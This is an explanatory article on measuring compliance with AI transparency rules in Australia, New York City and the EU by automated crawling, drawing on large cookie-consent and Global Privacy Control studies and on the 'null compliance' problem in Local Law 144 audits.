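# Measuring compliance with AI transparency rules automatically across thousands of organisations

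## What AI transparency rules require and how an automated audit works

AI transparency rules require organisations to make information public about the artificial intelligence they build or use. Depending on the rule, this disclosure may be a document on a website, a notice in a chat window or a signal hidden in an image file. The organisations in scope, meaning those a rule applies to, range from a small group of model developers to many thousands of ordinary businesses.

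An automated audit uses software to check whether many organisations comply with a rule. A crawler, a program that visits and saves web pages, collects their public pages. A second program, now often a language model, assesses those pages against the rule. The audit then calculates a compliance rate and flags each organisation that appears to be in breach.

The method comes from the study of privacy law, particularly the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, requires organisations that handle personal data to tell people what they collect, why, and how long they keep it. The CCPA, in effect since January 2020, covers for-profit businesses above certain thresholds of revenue or data volume. It lets Californians see and delete the data a business holds on them, and stop the business from selling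 or sharing it. It also requires businesses to honour Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that tells a website not to sell or share the visitor's data. Both laws led organisations to put privacy policies, consent banners and opt-out links on their public websites, and researchers learned to collect and classify these in bulk.

With AI rules, the place where the evidence appears decides what the software has to do.

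### Published documents

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which sets technology policy for the Australian federal government, has required agencies to publish an AI transparency statement since 28 February 2025. The DTA's *Standard for AI transparency statements* binds all non-corporate Commonwealth entities, the departments and agencies that are legally part of the federal government. Corporate bodies with their own legal identity fall outside it, and so do the defence portfolio and the intelligence agencies. A statement must cover nine items:

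- the agency's intentions behind using or not using AI
- its current uses, classified by usage pattern
- its current uses, classified by domain
- whether the public may interact directly with AI or its outputs
- whether any use may significantly affect the public
- how the agency monitors and maintains its AI systems
- what safeguards protect staff and the public
- how the agency complies with the government's wider AI policy
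- contact details for questions and safety concerns

Agencies must also show when the statement was last updated and review it at least once a year. They do not have to list individual uses. The duty rests on government policy and carries no penalty. In Open Forum's *Agencies must embrace AI transparency*, researchers who had searched for the statements called the duty "toothless in practice".

A much wider Australian duty starts on 10 December 2026, when privacy policies must begin to describe automated decisions. The Privacy Act covers federal agencies, organisations with an annual turnover above A$3 million and some smaller ones. In May, the national privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), explained the new test in its *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026). The duty applies when three conditions are all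 met: the organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it; the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests; and the program uses personal information about that person.

An organisation that meets the test must state what kinds of personal information its programs use, what kinds of decisions they make alone, and what kinds they contribute to substantially and directly. It does not have to notify the people affected. "Computer program" is broader than AI and includes simple rule-based software. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* warns that the duty may apply even where a person makes the final decision. Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act* points out that the duty also covers decisions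 made from old data after the start date. The regulator, the OAIC, published material on what the policies must contain only ten weeks before the duty begins, in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026).

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion in the city. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its website. The summary shows how often the tool selects candidates, or scores them above the median, by sex and by racial or ethnic group. It also gives each group's impact ratio, which is the group's rate divided by the highest group's rate. The law applies only where the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement,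 which a job applicant or a crawler cannot check from outside the organisation.

The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that takes effect in stages, adds a document of another kind. Providers of general-purpose AI models, the models on which many different products run, must publish a summary of the content they used for training, following a template from the European Commission. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, though providers whose models were on the market before then have until 2 August 2027. The Commission gained full powers to enforce the rules for such models on 2 August 2026, according to Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*

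### Notices inside an interface

Article 50(1) of the AI Act covers chatbots, voice assistants, AI agents and similar systems. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design these systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI no later than the start of their first interaction. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name.

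The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not legally binding, break the scope into four conditions. The product must be an AI system, which excludes traditional out-of-office emails and rule-based quick replies. Its provider must intend it for a two-way exchange. The exchange must be direct, so AI that helps a customer service worker draft replies is not covered. The other party must be a human being. No notice is necessary if it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that the exchange is with an AI system. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* adds that providers should read this exception narrowly. Some law enforcement systems are also exempt.

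For an auditor, the most useful part of the guidelines is a list of notices that are not enough on their own: a sentence in the terms and conditions, the word "assistant", a general line such as "Services on this website use AI", or a technical remark that the system uses large language models. A crawler that only searches a site's pages for the word "AI" would therefore pass many sites that break the rule. The software has to open the chat window and record what a visitor sees before or during the first exchange.

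The audit then has to identify who is responsible. A bank that has a chatbot built and runs it under its own brand is a provider, but if it installs a finished assistant sold under a vendor's name, the vendor is the provider. So a chat window without a notice may indicate a breach by a company other than the website's owner.

### Machine-readable marks

Under Article 50(2), providers of systems that generate or manipulate audio, images, video or text must make sure that the output carries a machine-readable mark, such as metadata or a watermark. The rule exempts source code, very short strings of characters, the results of standard editing such as spelling correction, and output that passes only between machines.

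New systems have had to comply since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market before that date had a grace period until 2 December 2026 (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The European Commission allowed no grace period for any other part of Article 50, so older chatbots have needed their notices since August. Breaches of either duty can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and national market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement.

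In an early example of marking, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, embeds an invisible watermark in text from models released after 2 August and attaches metadata about origin to some files. Kovalchuk notes that taking a screenshot or re-saving a file can remove the record of its origin. An auditor who tests pictures found on the open web therefore cannot tell whether an unmarked picture never had a mark or lost it. It is safer to generate fresh output from each system and run a detector that can read that provider's mark.

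Article 50 also places duties on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. For instance, they must label deepfakes in a way that people can perceive without special tools, so a provider's hidden mark is not enough.

### An audit in five steps

The National Lighthouse Office is an invented non-corporate Commonwealth entity outside the defence portfolio. Its AI transparency statement covers all nine items and shows a date. An auditor wants to know what share of Australian agencies meets the DTA's standard. Since the Office complies, any flag against it would be a mistake, and that mistake could happen at any step of the audit.

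The auditor first lists the organisations. This list is the sampling frame, and it provides the denominator of the compliance rate. The auditor could sensibly start with a register of government entities and remove the corporate bodies and the defence and intelligence agencies. If the register predates the Lighthouse Office, the audit will miss the Office. If the Office is on the list but was created only two months ago, it is not yet in breach, because new agencies have three months to comply.

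DTA (2026) announced a central register of AI transparency statements on 31 March. The register, *Australian Government AI transparency statements*, lists only entities that have already published a statement. An auditor who used it as the sampling frame would therefore find a statement for almost every agency on it and miss the agencies that had not published one.

Even a correct list of non-compliant organisations can mislead readers about who is to blame. The DTA admits that it failed to reach a small number of entities when the duty began. Two accounting standards bodies learned of the duty only on 26 March 2025 and complied the next day. A crawl in mid-March would have correctly flagged both as non-compliant, even though nobody had told them about the duty.

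Next, the crawler looks for the disclosure by opening the Office's home page and following links likely to lead to it. The DTA recommends linking to the statement from the website's global menu, but the Office keeps its statement in a PDF three clicks from the home page, under "Corporate information". A crawler that stops after two clicks will record that the Office has no statement. A crawler may also make the opposite error and record a press release about AI as the statement of an agency that has none.

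Extraction turns the saved file into plain text. Software usually strips out menus, banners and footers to leave only the substance. The Office prints its "last updated" date in the footer and presents its usage patterns as a picture of a table, so both are missing from the extracted text, although the saved file still contains them.

A language model is then given the text and checks whether the statement covers each of the nine items. On monitoring, the Office has written that staff test every AI system each quarter and switch off those that fail. The standard requires agencies to outline how they monitor their systems "throughout their lifecycle" but does not specify how much detail they must give. A lenient model accepts the Office's sentence, while a strict one flags it because it does not mention what happens before a system goes live, and two human lawyers might disagree in the same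 way.

Two numbers measure how well the judging works. Sensitivity is the share of real breaches that the audit flags, and specificity is the share of compliant organisations that it leaves unflagged. Suppose 100 agencies have statements, of which 80 are complete and 20 lack something, and that sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The audit flags 18 of the 20 defective statements and 8 of the 80 complete ones. It therefore reports 74% compliance, when the true figure is 80%. Of its 26 flags, 8 are wrong, or nearly a third. A regulator could more easily accept these errors when estimating the overall compliance rate than when deciding which agencies to send warning letters.

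The last step is to compute the compliance rate, which requires deciding how to count agencies where the crawler found no statement. Imagine an audit of 100 agencies in which the crawler finds 85 statements and the model passes 60 of them. The auditor can report that 60% of agencies comply, or that 71% of the statements found are complete. Some of the other 15 agencies may have published nothing, while others, like the Lighthouse Office with its buried PDF, may have a good statement that the crawler missed. Counting all 15 as breaches makes compliance look worse than it is, but leaving them out lets agencies avoid a breach by not publishing. If the audit reports the number of agencies, statements found and statements passed, readers can make their own allowance for the missing statements.

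Any such rate also reflects only what was published on the day of the crawl. ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker* describes a project that saves and compares successive versions of the Australian statements, whereas earlier audits used a single snapshot.

### Presence, content and truth

A compliance rate can measure whether disclosures are present, whether they contain what the rule requires, or whether they are true. Each check takes more evidence than the one before, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the next.

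The APS AI Tracker, a website that follows changes in Australian agencies' AI statements, has monitored the privacy regulator's statement since November 2025. Until October 2026, the regulator stated that it did not use AI for any of its functions. On 23 October, according to the tracker's *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner*, the regulator replaced this with a statement that describes AI use in corporate work, service delivery, public advice and case management, and commits it not to use AI to make statutory or administrative decisions. The tracker uses a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to read each change, and the model flagged that the "last updated" date was still a placeholder, "XXXXX".

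The regulator passes the presence check throughout. Its new statement is much fuller than the old one but fails the date requirement, and software detected this failure. This method cannot check whether a statement is true. The page does not show when the old denial stopped being accurate, or whether staff keep to the new commitment about decisions. Checking that would take interviews, internal records or some other source besides the statement.

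An agency can address all nine items of the rule in sentences so general that they would fit any other agency. This is literal compliance, where a disclosure answers each item, and so passes a checklist, but tells the reader almost nothing.

Public sources can sometimes show in part whether disclosures are true, but they are limited. In October 2025 the OAIC looked at 23 government agencies that had legal authority to automate decisions, and compared what they published under freedom of information law with outside sources. It found that 17% disclosed using automation in those publications and another 9% probably used it without disclosing it there. It could not identify any use by the remaining 74%.

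### Three views on measuring compliance

One view is that software can measure compliance across whole populations of organisations. Disclosures are public, the rules often list what disclosures must contain, and software has already done comparable work on privacy policies.

Sceptics reply that outsiders often cannot tell which organisations a rule covers, because that may depend on internal facts, such as how much weight a manager gives to a program's score. When outsiders find no disclosure and cannot tell whether one was required, the result is null compliance, which shows neither that the organisation broke the rule nor that it complied.

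A third group wants organisations to file their disclosures in a public register so that auditors don't have to search for them. Auditors could then concentrate on what the disclosures contain and whether it is true.

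## The case for auditing by machine, from privacy-law measurement

Software can check every organisation on a list, including those that nobody has complained about. It can repeat the check every month, and each extra organisation adds very little to the cost. Supporters of automated audits can cite a decade of privacy research, especially studies of whether websites obey European cookie law.

A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some cookies are essential, such as those that keep a shopping cart or a login working. Others track visitors for analytics or advertising. The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires a site to get consent before storing any cookie that its service does not strictly need. Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if the visitor gives it freely, for specific purposes and through a clear positive act, so silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count.

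Complaints are a poor way to find breaches of these rules. A visitor who clicks "reject" sees the cookie banner disappear but can't easily tell whether the site stored advertising cookies anyway. A crawler can check this by inspecting the browser.

### How a consent study works

*Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues, 2024) describes a crawler that works on cookie banners of almost any design. It opens each site in a browser with no stored cookies, using an internet address in Germany so that the site treats it as a European visitor. It then looks for the banner among the parts of the page that sit on top of the rest or match a public list used by ad blockers. To count as a banner, a part must contain a sentence with the word "cookie" and a verb, which excludes the bare "cookie policy" links that many sites put in their footers.

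Next, the crawler clicks through the banner, including any second layer behind a "settings" button. A language model that the team trained on 2,353 button texts sorts the buttons into accept, reject, close, save, settings and other. If clicking a supposed "reject" button does not remove the banner, the crawler discards that label.

The crawler then tests each available choice separately. It accepts cookies, rejects them, closes the banner, saves the default settings or does nothing. After each choice, it visits a few random pages of the site and records the cookies in the browser. It visits these extra pages because many sites set some cookies only after the visitor moves on from the home page.

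Another model sorts the recorded cookies by purpose, using features such as their names, expiry dates and contents. The program treats a site as tracking its visitors only if it finds at least two analytics or advertising cookies, so one misclassified cookie is not enough to flag a site. In a test on 3,000 sites, 98.7% of the sites that the model labelled as tracking did track visitors, and the model identified 91.8% of all the sites that did.

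Finally, the program compares its records with the law. Suppose an online bookshop sets one cookie for the shopping cart when the page loads. After the crawler clicks "reject", the browser holds the cart cookie and four advertising cookies. The program flags the shop for ignoring a refusal, regardless of what the banner said. If the shop had set the same four cookies without showing a banner, the program would have flagged a missing notice instead.

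### What the large crawls found

One way to judge compliance is to examine the design of consent banners. For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues spent three days in September 2019 crawling the 10,000 most visited websites in the UK. Their software could read banners from the five most common consent management platforms, which sell ready-made banners to website owners, and it captured 680.

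The team tested whether each site met three conditions: consent required a positive act, refusing everything took no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional box was ticked in advance. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three, and half had no "reject all" button anywhere. The researchers treated 11.8% as an upper limit on compliance because they had left out legal requirements that software could not easily judge, such as whether a banner described its purposes specifically enough.

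Of the 80 sites that passed, 73 used the same platform, Quantcast. None of the 83 sites that used Crownpeak passed. Nouwens and colleagues therefore suggested that regulators could require the platforms to sell only compliant designs, which would correct many websites at once. An official handling complaints about one website at a time would be unlikely to notice that compliance varied by platform.

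A well-designed banner can still record the wrong answer. Matte, Bielova and Santos (2019) checked for this in *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* by reading the consent record that each banner leaves in the browser. Many banners use a standard format from IAB Europe, an online advertising trade body, in which advertisers receive a short code showing what the visitor has agreed to. The researchers crawled 22,949 European sites and decoded the records from the 1,426 that used this format.

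On 141 of these sites, or 10%, the banner recorded consent before the visitor did anything. The researchers then clicked the banners by hand on 560 sites in languages they could read. Of the 508 sites that allowed a refusal, 27 recorded full consent after the researchers had refused. Nearly half had options selected in advance. Of the 560 sites, 54% had at least one suspected violation. Matte and colleagues call the violations "suspected" because they think only a court can settle whether a practice is illegal.

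Software can also compare what a cookie banner declares with what the site does. Some platforms publish a list of a site's cookies and their purposes. For *Automating Cookie Consent and GDPR Violation Detection* (2022), Bollinger, Kubicek and colleagues scanned nearly six million domains for such platforms and analysed 29,398 sites. On 82.5% of them, the browser received at least one cookie missing from the banner's list. On 69.7%, the site set non-essential cookies before the visitor made a choice.

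Bollinger's team found at least one potential violation on 94.7% of sites. But Bouhoula and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that study, later pointed out that most of its checks rely on a cookie-by-cookie list, which privacy law does not require. A site could fail one of these checks because of a mistake in details it did not have to publish.

The 2024 crawl avoided this problem by testing any site with any kind of banner. Bouhoula and colleagues started from 97,090 sites that were popular in 15 European countries and successfully crawled 85,443 of them, in eleven languages. They found at least one potential violation on 72.2%. Each of their main results has its own denominator:

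- Of 64,828 sites with analytics or advertising cookies, 32.0% showed no banner.
- Of 33,431 sites whose banner had an accept button, 56.7% had no reject button.
- Of 48,843 sites with a banner, 73.4% set analytics or advertising cookies before the visitor made a choice.
- Of 16,231 sites with a reject button, 65.4% set such cookies after the crawler had clicked it.

The researchers checked 500 randomly chosen sites by hand to see how often the software was wrong. It found 49 of the 78 sites that ignored a refusal (a sensitivity of 63%) and wrongly flagged five others, so it undercounted these breaches. Flags for a missing banner were less reliable. About one in five was wrong, mostly because the crawler had overlooked a banner. Allowing for this error reduces the estimated share of sites without a banner from 32% to 25%.

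A site that sets only essential cookies does not need consent, so a missing banner is not always a breach. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026), a UK study from November, found no cookie notice on 49% of 2,061 sites and counted each absence as a violation. Bouhoula's team counted a banner as missing only where it had detected cookies that require one, so its lower figure is a better estimate of how many sites break the rule.

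### Why the results differ

The studies disagree widely about how many sites ignore a refusal. Matte's team put the figure at 5%, and Bollinger's put it at 66% among sites that used the Cookiebot platform. To investigate the difference, Bouhoula and colleagues applied their own tests to the sites in their sample that used the same platforms or consent format as each earlier study.

| Breach | Earlier study | Earlier result | Result in the 2024 crawl |
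|---|---|---|---|
| Consent assumed before any choice | Nouwens and colleagues | 32.5% | 72.2% |
| Consent assumed before any choice | Matte and colleagues | 10% | 85.6% |
| Consent assumed before any choice | Bollinger and colleagues | 69.7% | 66.0% |
| Refusal ignored | Matte and colleagues | 5% | 81.9% |
| Refusal ignored | Bollinger and colleagues | 66.4% | 55.2% |

The results are closest where both teams recorded cookies. Nouwens's team looked at the banner's settings, and Matte's looked at the stored record of consent. A site can record a refusal correctly and still set advertising cookies. Such a site passes Matte's test, but Bouhoula's flags it.

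Time may explain part of the gap, since more than three years separated the 2019 crawls from the list of sites that Bouhoula's team used. The mix of sites using IAB Europe's format had probably changed too. Belgium's privacy regulator had challenged the format, and Bouhoula's team suggests that the more cautious platforms may have dropped it, leaving those more willing to take legal risks. Even so, the difference between 5% and 82% shows that an audit's result depends heavily on whether the software reads what an organisation has recorded about its conduct or observes the conduct itself.

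### Opt-out signals in California

Under California's law, by contrast, a business may sell a visitor's data until the visitor objects. One way to object is to turn on Global Privacy Control, a signal sent by the browser. A crawler can test whether a site responds by loading it twice, once with the signal off and once with it on. Many sites use a short code, called a privacy string, to tell advertisers whether the visitor has opted out. If the code changes from "no" to "yes" when the signal is on, the site appears to honour it.

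Charatan and Birrell (2023), in *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back*, ran this test on 25,000 popular websites thirteen times between November 2022 and November 2023. They used a server in California so that sites would respond as they do to Californians. The crawler also looked for a home page link that let visitors opt out of the sale of their data. In a manual check of 100 sites, the crawler was right about the link on 96 and about the privacy string on 97.

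During that year, an amendment to the CCPA took effect. From January 2023, businesses that honoured automatic signals no longer had to provide an opt-out link. The number of sites that honoured the signal tripled from 235 in November 2022 to 715 in January 2023, then rose slowly to 814. It did not visibly jump when enforcement of the amended law began in July 2023. The number of sites that accepted only the automatic signal rose from 23 to 340, and people whose browsers could not send the signal had no way to opt out on those sites. Detecting these changes required more than one crawl.

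Charatan and Birrell wanted to learn what Californians encounter online, and a broad list of 25,000 sites suited that purpose. They did not expect every site to be in scope, since the law covers only certain businesses, and they knew that the list included foreign-language sites and domains that ordinary users never visit. They did not present their figures as compliance rates. The 814 sites are about 3% of the list, but that percentage does not measure how many businesses had broken the law.

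The same uncertainty affects another of their findings. About 24% of the sites that had an opt-out link in November 2022 later offered no way to opt out. The amendment had also raised one of the law's thresholds from 50,000 consumers to 100,000, and Charatan and Birrell concluded that these sites had probably fallen out of scope. That is plausible, but the crawler could not distinguish such sites from ones that had stopped complying.

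To get closer to a compliance rate, a study has to estimate which sites the law covers. Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, did this using public evidence of traffic and tracking. They chose 11,708 sites whose traffic suggested at least 100,000 Californian visitors a year, then looked for trackers from companies likely to collect or buy personal data. They decided which trackers to count by reading a sample of the companies' privacy policies. In the categories they kept, 95% of the sampled policies allowed the company to buy or collect such data.

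Hausladen and colleagues then checked four signals of a visitor's choice, including the privacy string. A site passed only if every signal it used showed that the visitor had opted out. The pass rate was 44% in December 2023, 43% in February 2024 and 45% in April 2024. Because the three results are similar, a temporary fault is unlikely to explain the low pass rate.

But the researchers calculated these rates only from sites that used at least one of the four signals, which were about a third of the sites that appeared to sell or share data. The crawler had nothing to read on the rest. Some of those sites may have honoured opt-outs in a way the software could not detect, and others may have ignored them. The 45% is therefore not a compliance rate for all covered businesses.

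Both California studies also relied on what a site reports to its advertisers. As Charatan and Birrell acknowledge, a site could change its privacy string and still sell the visitor's data. The sale may happen between companies' servers, where a crawler cannot detect it.

### Coverage, repetition and cost

Even with these limits, crawlers can cover far more organisations than people can. Bouhoula's team processed about 300 sites an hour on one consumer-grade desktop computer. At that speed, 97,090 sites take roughly two weeks. A person spending fifteen minutes on each site would need more than 24,000 hours. In Matte's study, an automatic visit took about 11 seconds, while a visit in which a researcher clicked the banner took 30 to 40 seconds.

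Most of the human work comes before and after the crawl. People have to turn the law into tests, label examples for the models and check a sample of the results. They also have to confirm the flags, because Bouhoula and colleagues warn that courts and regulators should not impose fines based on automated findings alone. Their crawl flagged more than 60,000 sites, which would take about 5,000 hours to confirm at five minutes each.

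The crawls can also help a regulator with a small staff choose which flags to pursue. Hausladen and colleagues recommend starting with big web publishers, which tend to use the same privacy strings on all their sites, so correcting one publisher's system improves many sites. Nouwens's team suggests regulating the banner platforms for a similar reason.

Low costs have also made audits attractive to private companies. According to Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured*, webXray sells its auditing tool to lawyers looking for privacy violations and to businesses checking their own sites. Its audit of popular websites indicated that most still tracked visitors who had opted out. webXray has a commercial interest in finding breaches, so its results carry less weight than those of researchers who publish their methods and error rates.

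Once the software exists, repeating a crawl is easy. Bouhoula and colleagues suggest using their method before and after a new law or court decision to measure the effect on compliance. Auditors who archive AI disclosures could also apply a better test devised in 2028 to statements from 2026. They would have to save the full pages, because a new test could not be run on a summary or score.

Coverage is also limited to the sites on the software's list that it can load and read. Bouhoula's team left out Greek websites because its translation software turned the Greek for "Accept all cookies" into "Cookie policy". Some sites detect crawlers and may show them something different from what a person would see.

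### From cookies to AI disclosures

Some AI disclosures, such as Australian agencies' transparency statements, should be easier to audit than cookie banners. Bouhoula's crawler had to find banners of unknown design, identify what their buttons did and read text in eleven languages. Software that can do this can probably also find a page called "AI transparency statement" and look for a contact address. Repeated crawls could show whether agencies update their statements each year, as the standard requires.

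Chatbot notices and machine-readable marks are closer to cookies, because an auditor can directly observe the regulated behaviour by opening a chat window or running a detector on a newly generated picture.

A written statement provides much weaker evidence. A crawler can detect when a site promises to respect a refusal and then stores advertising cookies, because the cookies appear in the visitor's browser. But when an agency writes that staff check every decision its AI system recommends, the crawler has no way to test the claim, because the system runs inside the agency.

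The cookie research suggests that an audit of words alone could be misleading. Bouhoula and colleagues found that among the top 1,000 sites in each country, 24% of those that needed a cookie banner had none, compared with 56% in the least popular group. Of the popular sites, 16% failed to declare why they used cookies, against 35% of the least popular. Yet the popular sites ignored refusals more often, in 70% of cases compared with 57%. An audit of the banners alone would have missed this and ranked the popular sites as more compliant.

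## The objection that outsiders cannot tell who is breaking the rule

A crawler can often detect the cookies that require a website to show a consent banner. But many AI rules depend on facts known only inside the organisation, such as how much a program's score counted in a hiring decision. Sceptics argue that an auditor who finds no disclosure under such a rule has learned almost nothing about whether the organisation broke it, however good the crawler is.

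Their main example is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to notify candidates about certain hiring tools and to publish bias audits. Jacob Metcalf of the Data & Society Research Institute, who co-wrote the main study of compliance, told the Wall Street Journal that employers have "almost unlimited discretion" to decide whether the law covers them, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024).

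### When a tool "substantially assists" a decision

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules. Its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), says that the law covers tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to help make employment decisions. The law applies only if the job is linked to an office in the city and the candidate has applied for a specific position. An employer therefore doesn't need an audit to use a program that searches a bank of CVs and chooses whom to invite to apply.

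The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool does this if the employer uses its score, ranking or other simple output in any of three ways:

- The employer relies on the output alone.
- The employer considers other criteria too, but gives the output more weight than any other.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds, including a person's judgement.

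Suppose a bank and an insurer license the same program, which scores job applicants from 0 to 100. The bank bases 34% of its decision on the score and 33% each on an interview and a written test. The insurer gives all three equal weight and never lets the score overrule the other two. Only the bank needs a bias audit, but an outsider could not tell the two employers apart, since the same person could apply to both and receive the same score.

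Few hiring managers calculate weights this precisely. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that a manager might pay most attention to the score while the company describes it as one factor among several. It adds that it is unclear how anyone would find out. Ben Fichter, whose company ConductorAI has audited tools for a few dozen vendors, told the Journal that many employers say a tool falls outside the law because it "doesn't entirely replace human decision-making". That reasoning is wrong because the rule also covers tools that only assist, but an employer can act on it without telling anyone.

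### What 155 investigators found

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested how much an outsider could learn about compliance. They compiled a list of 511 employers, mainly ones that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, and added leading internship providers and employers identified in a pilot study. They then drew 391 employers at random.

Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell students searched for each employer's audit and notice. Like job seekers, they spent up to 30 minutes for each employer checking the company's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. They did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The researchers told them to record anything that might be relevant, then removed the false positives. Consumer Reports also emailed the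 employers to ask what the students had missed, and found two more audits through the 26 replies.

| Employers | Number | Audits found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The sample leans towards companies that hire graduates into professional jobs, so these percentages do not describe New York employers in general. It also drew on a pilot study that had sought out published audits, which probably raised the count.

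Students searching for the documents often ran out of time after clicking through an average of 17 to 19 pages. Employers put the documents in footers, careers FAQs, drop-down menus and PDFs. A crawler could search faster, but it would have the same difficulty interpreting the absence of a visible audit at the 373 employers where nobody found one.

Wright and colleagues introduced the term null compliance for this difficulty. They stress that it describes what the public knows. Each employer is still either complying or not, even if nobody outside the company can tell which.

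They list seven possible reasons for finding nothing. The city's rule indicates which of them would be breaches:

| Reason for finding nothing | Is the employer in breach? |
|---|---|
| It does not use an automated hiring tool | No |
| It uses one but does not know about the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that its tool is out of scope | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking or waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
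| It has an audit but is withholding the results | Yes, if it is using the tool |
| It sends notices by email or post | No, but it must still publish the audit summary |
| It has put the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, because the audit summary must be clear and conspicuous |

There is evidence for both innocent and guilty explanations. Of the 26 employers that replied to Consumer Reports, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but, to comply with the law, did not use them for New York jobs. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reported that the law had led some employers to avoid the tools altogether.

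On the other hand, several audit firms told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. The clients had a motive to withhold it, since a published audit can become evidence in a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues calculate that breaking Local Law 144 would cost at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more.

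### The bounds on a compliance rate

The compliance rate is the share of covered employers that comply. Wright and colleagues had a count of the employers that complied but did not know how many the law covered. For the duty to post an audit alone, compliance was 18/391, or about 5%, if the law covered all 391 employers, and 100% if it covered only the 18 that posted audits.

The same reasoning works for any rule. Let N be the number of organisations in the sampling frame, D the number with a valid disclosure and S the unknown number in scope. Assume for now that the auditor finds every disclosure and that only organisations in scope publish one. The compliance rate is then D/S. S cannot be smaller than D or larger than N, so:

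D/N ≤ compliance rate ≤ 100%

A better crawler may raise the lower bound on compliance by finding more disclosures, but it cannot reduce the upper bound, which stays at 100% even if the auditor finds only one disclosure among a million organisations.

Some organisations also publish disclosures that the rule does not require of them, either from caution or to look good. One employer in the New York study posted a bias audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool was not covered. If three of the 18 employers were not covered, the lower bound would fall to 15/388, or 3.9%, and if none were covered, it would fall to zero.

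An independent estimate of AI use can narrow the range. If a reliable survey showed that 60% of the 391 employers, or about 235, used a hiring tool of the relevant kind, no more than 235 could be in scope. The lower bound would rise from 5% to 18/235, or 8%. The upper bound would still be 100%, because perhaps very few of those employers give the tool's score the most weight.

The auditor needs a minimum number of employers in scope to lower the upper bound on compliance. If confidential interviews showed that at least a quarter of the 235 employers rely on their tools heavily enough for the law to apply, at least 59 would be in scope, and compliance could be no higher than 18/59, or 31%. The auditor could then report that at least 41 employers were in breach, but could not identify any of them.

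Real estimates of AI use are less helpful. Wright and colleagues found no reliable figure for how many employers use covered tools. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for every public bias audit up to early November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, which they contrasted with an industry report that more than 98% of those companies use hiring software. These figures barely change the bounds, because dividing 2% by 98% gives a lower bound of 2.04% and the upper bound remains 100%. Many more employers also use software to manage applications than let its score outweigh everything else.

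### Three replies to the sceptics

An auditor could look for hiring software on employers' career pages. Most employers that use automated hiring tools lease them from vendors, and an "apply" button often leads to a vendor's website, which a crawler can recognise from the address. Hausladen and colleagues similarly used traffic and trackers in their California study to estimate which websites the privacy law covered.

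This would produce a better list of employers to question, but it would not show whether an employer had switched on the scoring features or how much the scores counted. It would also miss any employer that downloads applications and scores them with a separate program, so the number of employers in scope could be higher than the number with recognisable software.

Wright and colleagues propose making this kind of evidence more useful by changing the law to cover any system that scores or ranks job seekers, regardless of how the employer uses the result. The bank and the insurer would then have the same duty, and neither could argue about how much weight it gives the score. An outsider would still have to find out whether an employer had such a system.

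A legislature could go further and require every employer to publish either an audit or a statement that it uses no covered tool. An employer that published neither would clearly be in breach, and software could detect the breach. Some New York employers already publish such statements voluntarily. Students in the Cornell study mistakenly recorded several as transparency notices because the statements mentioned automated tools, if only to deny using them.

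The weakness of this reply is that employers who use AI may deny it. New York State has asked for a similar disclosure about layoffs since March 2025, when it added a box to its mass-layoff form for employers to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed. A little more than a year later, over 160 companies had filed notices and none had blamed AI or automation, according to the National Law Review.

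Employers elsewhere do give AI as a reason for job cuts. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) cites the firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas, which attributed 54,694 US job cuts to AI between January and November 2025, and 142,393 in the same months of 2026. These national totals do not prove that any New York filing was false, but they make it harder to believe that the blank boxes are a good measure of automation. A compulsory statement would make it clear who had to publish something, but outsiders could still doubt whether the statement was true.

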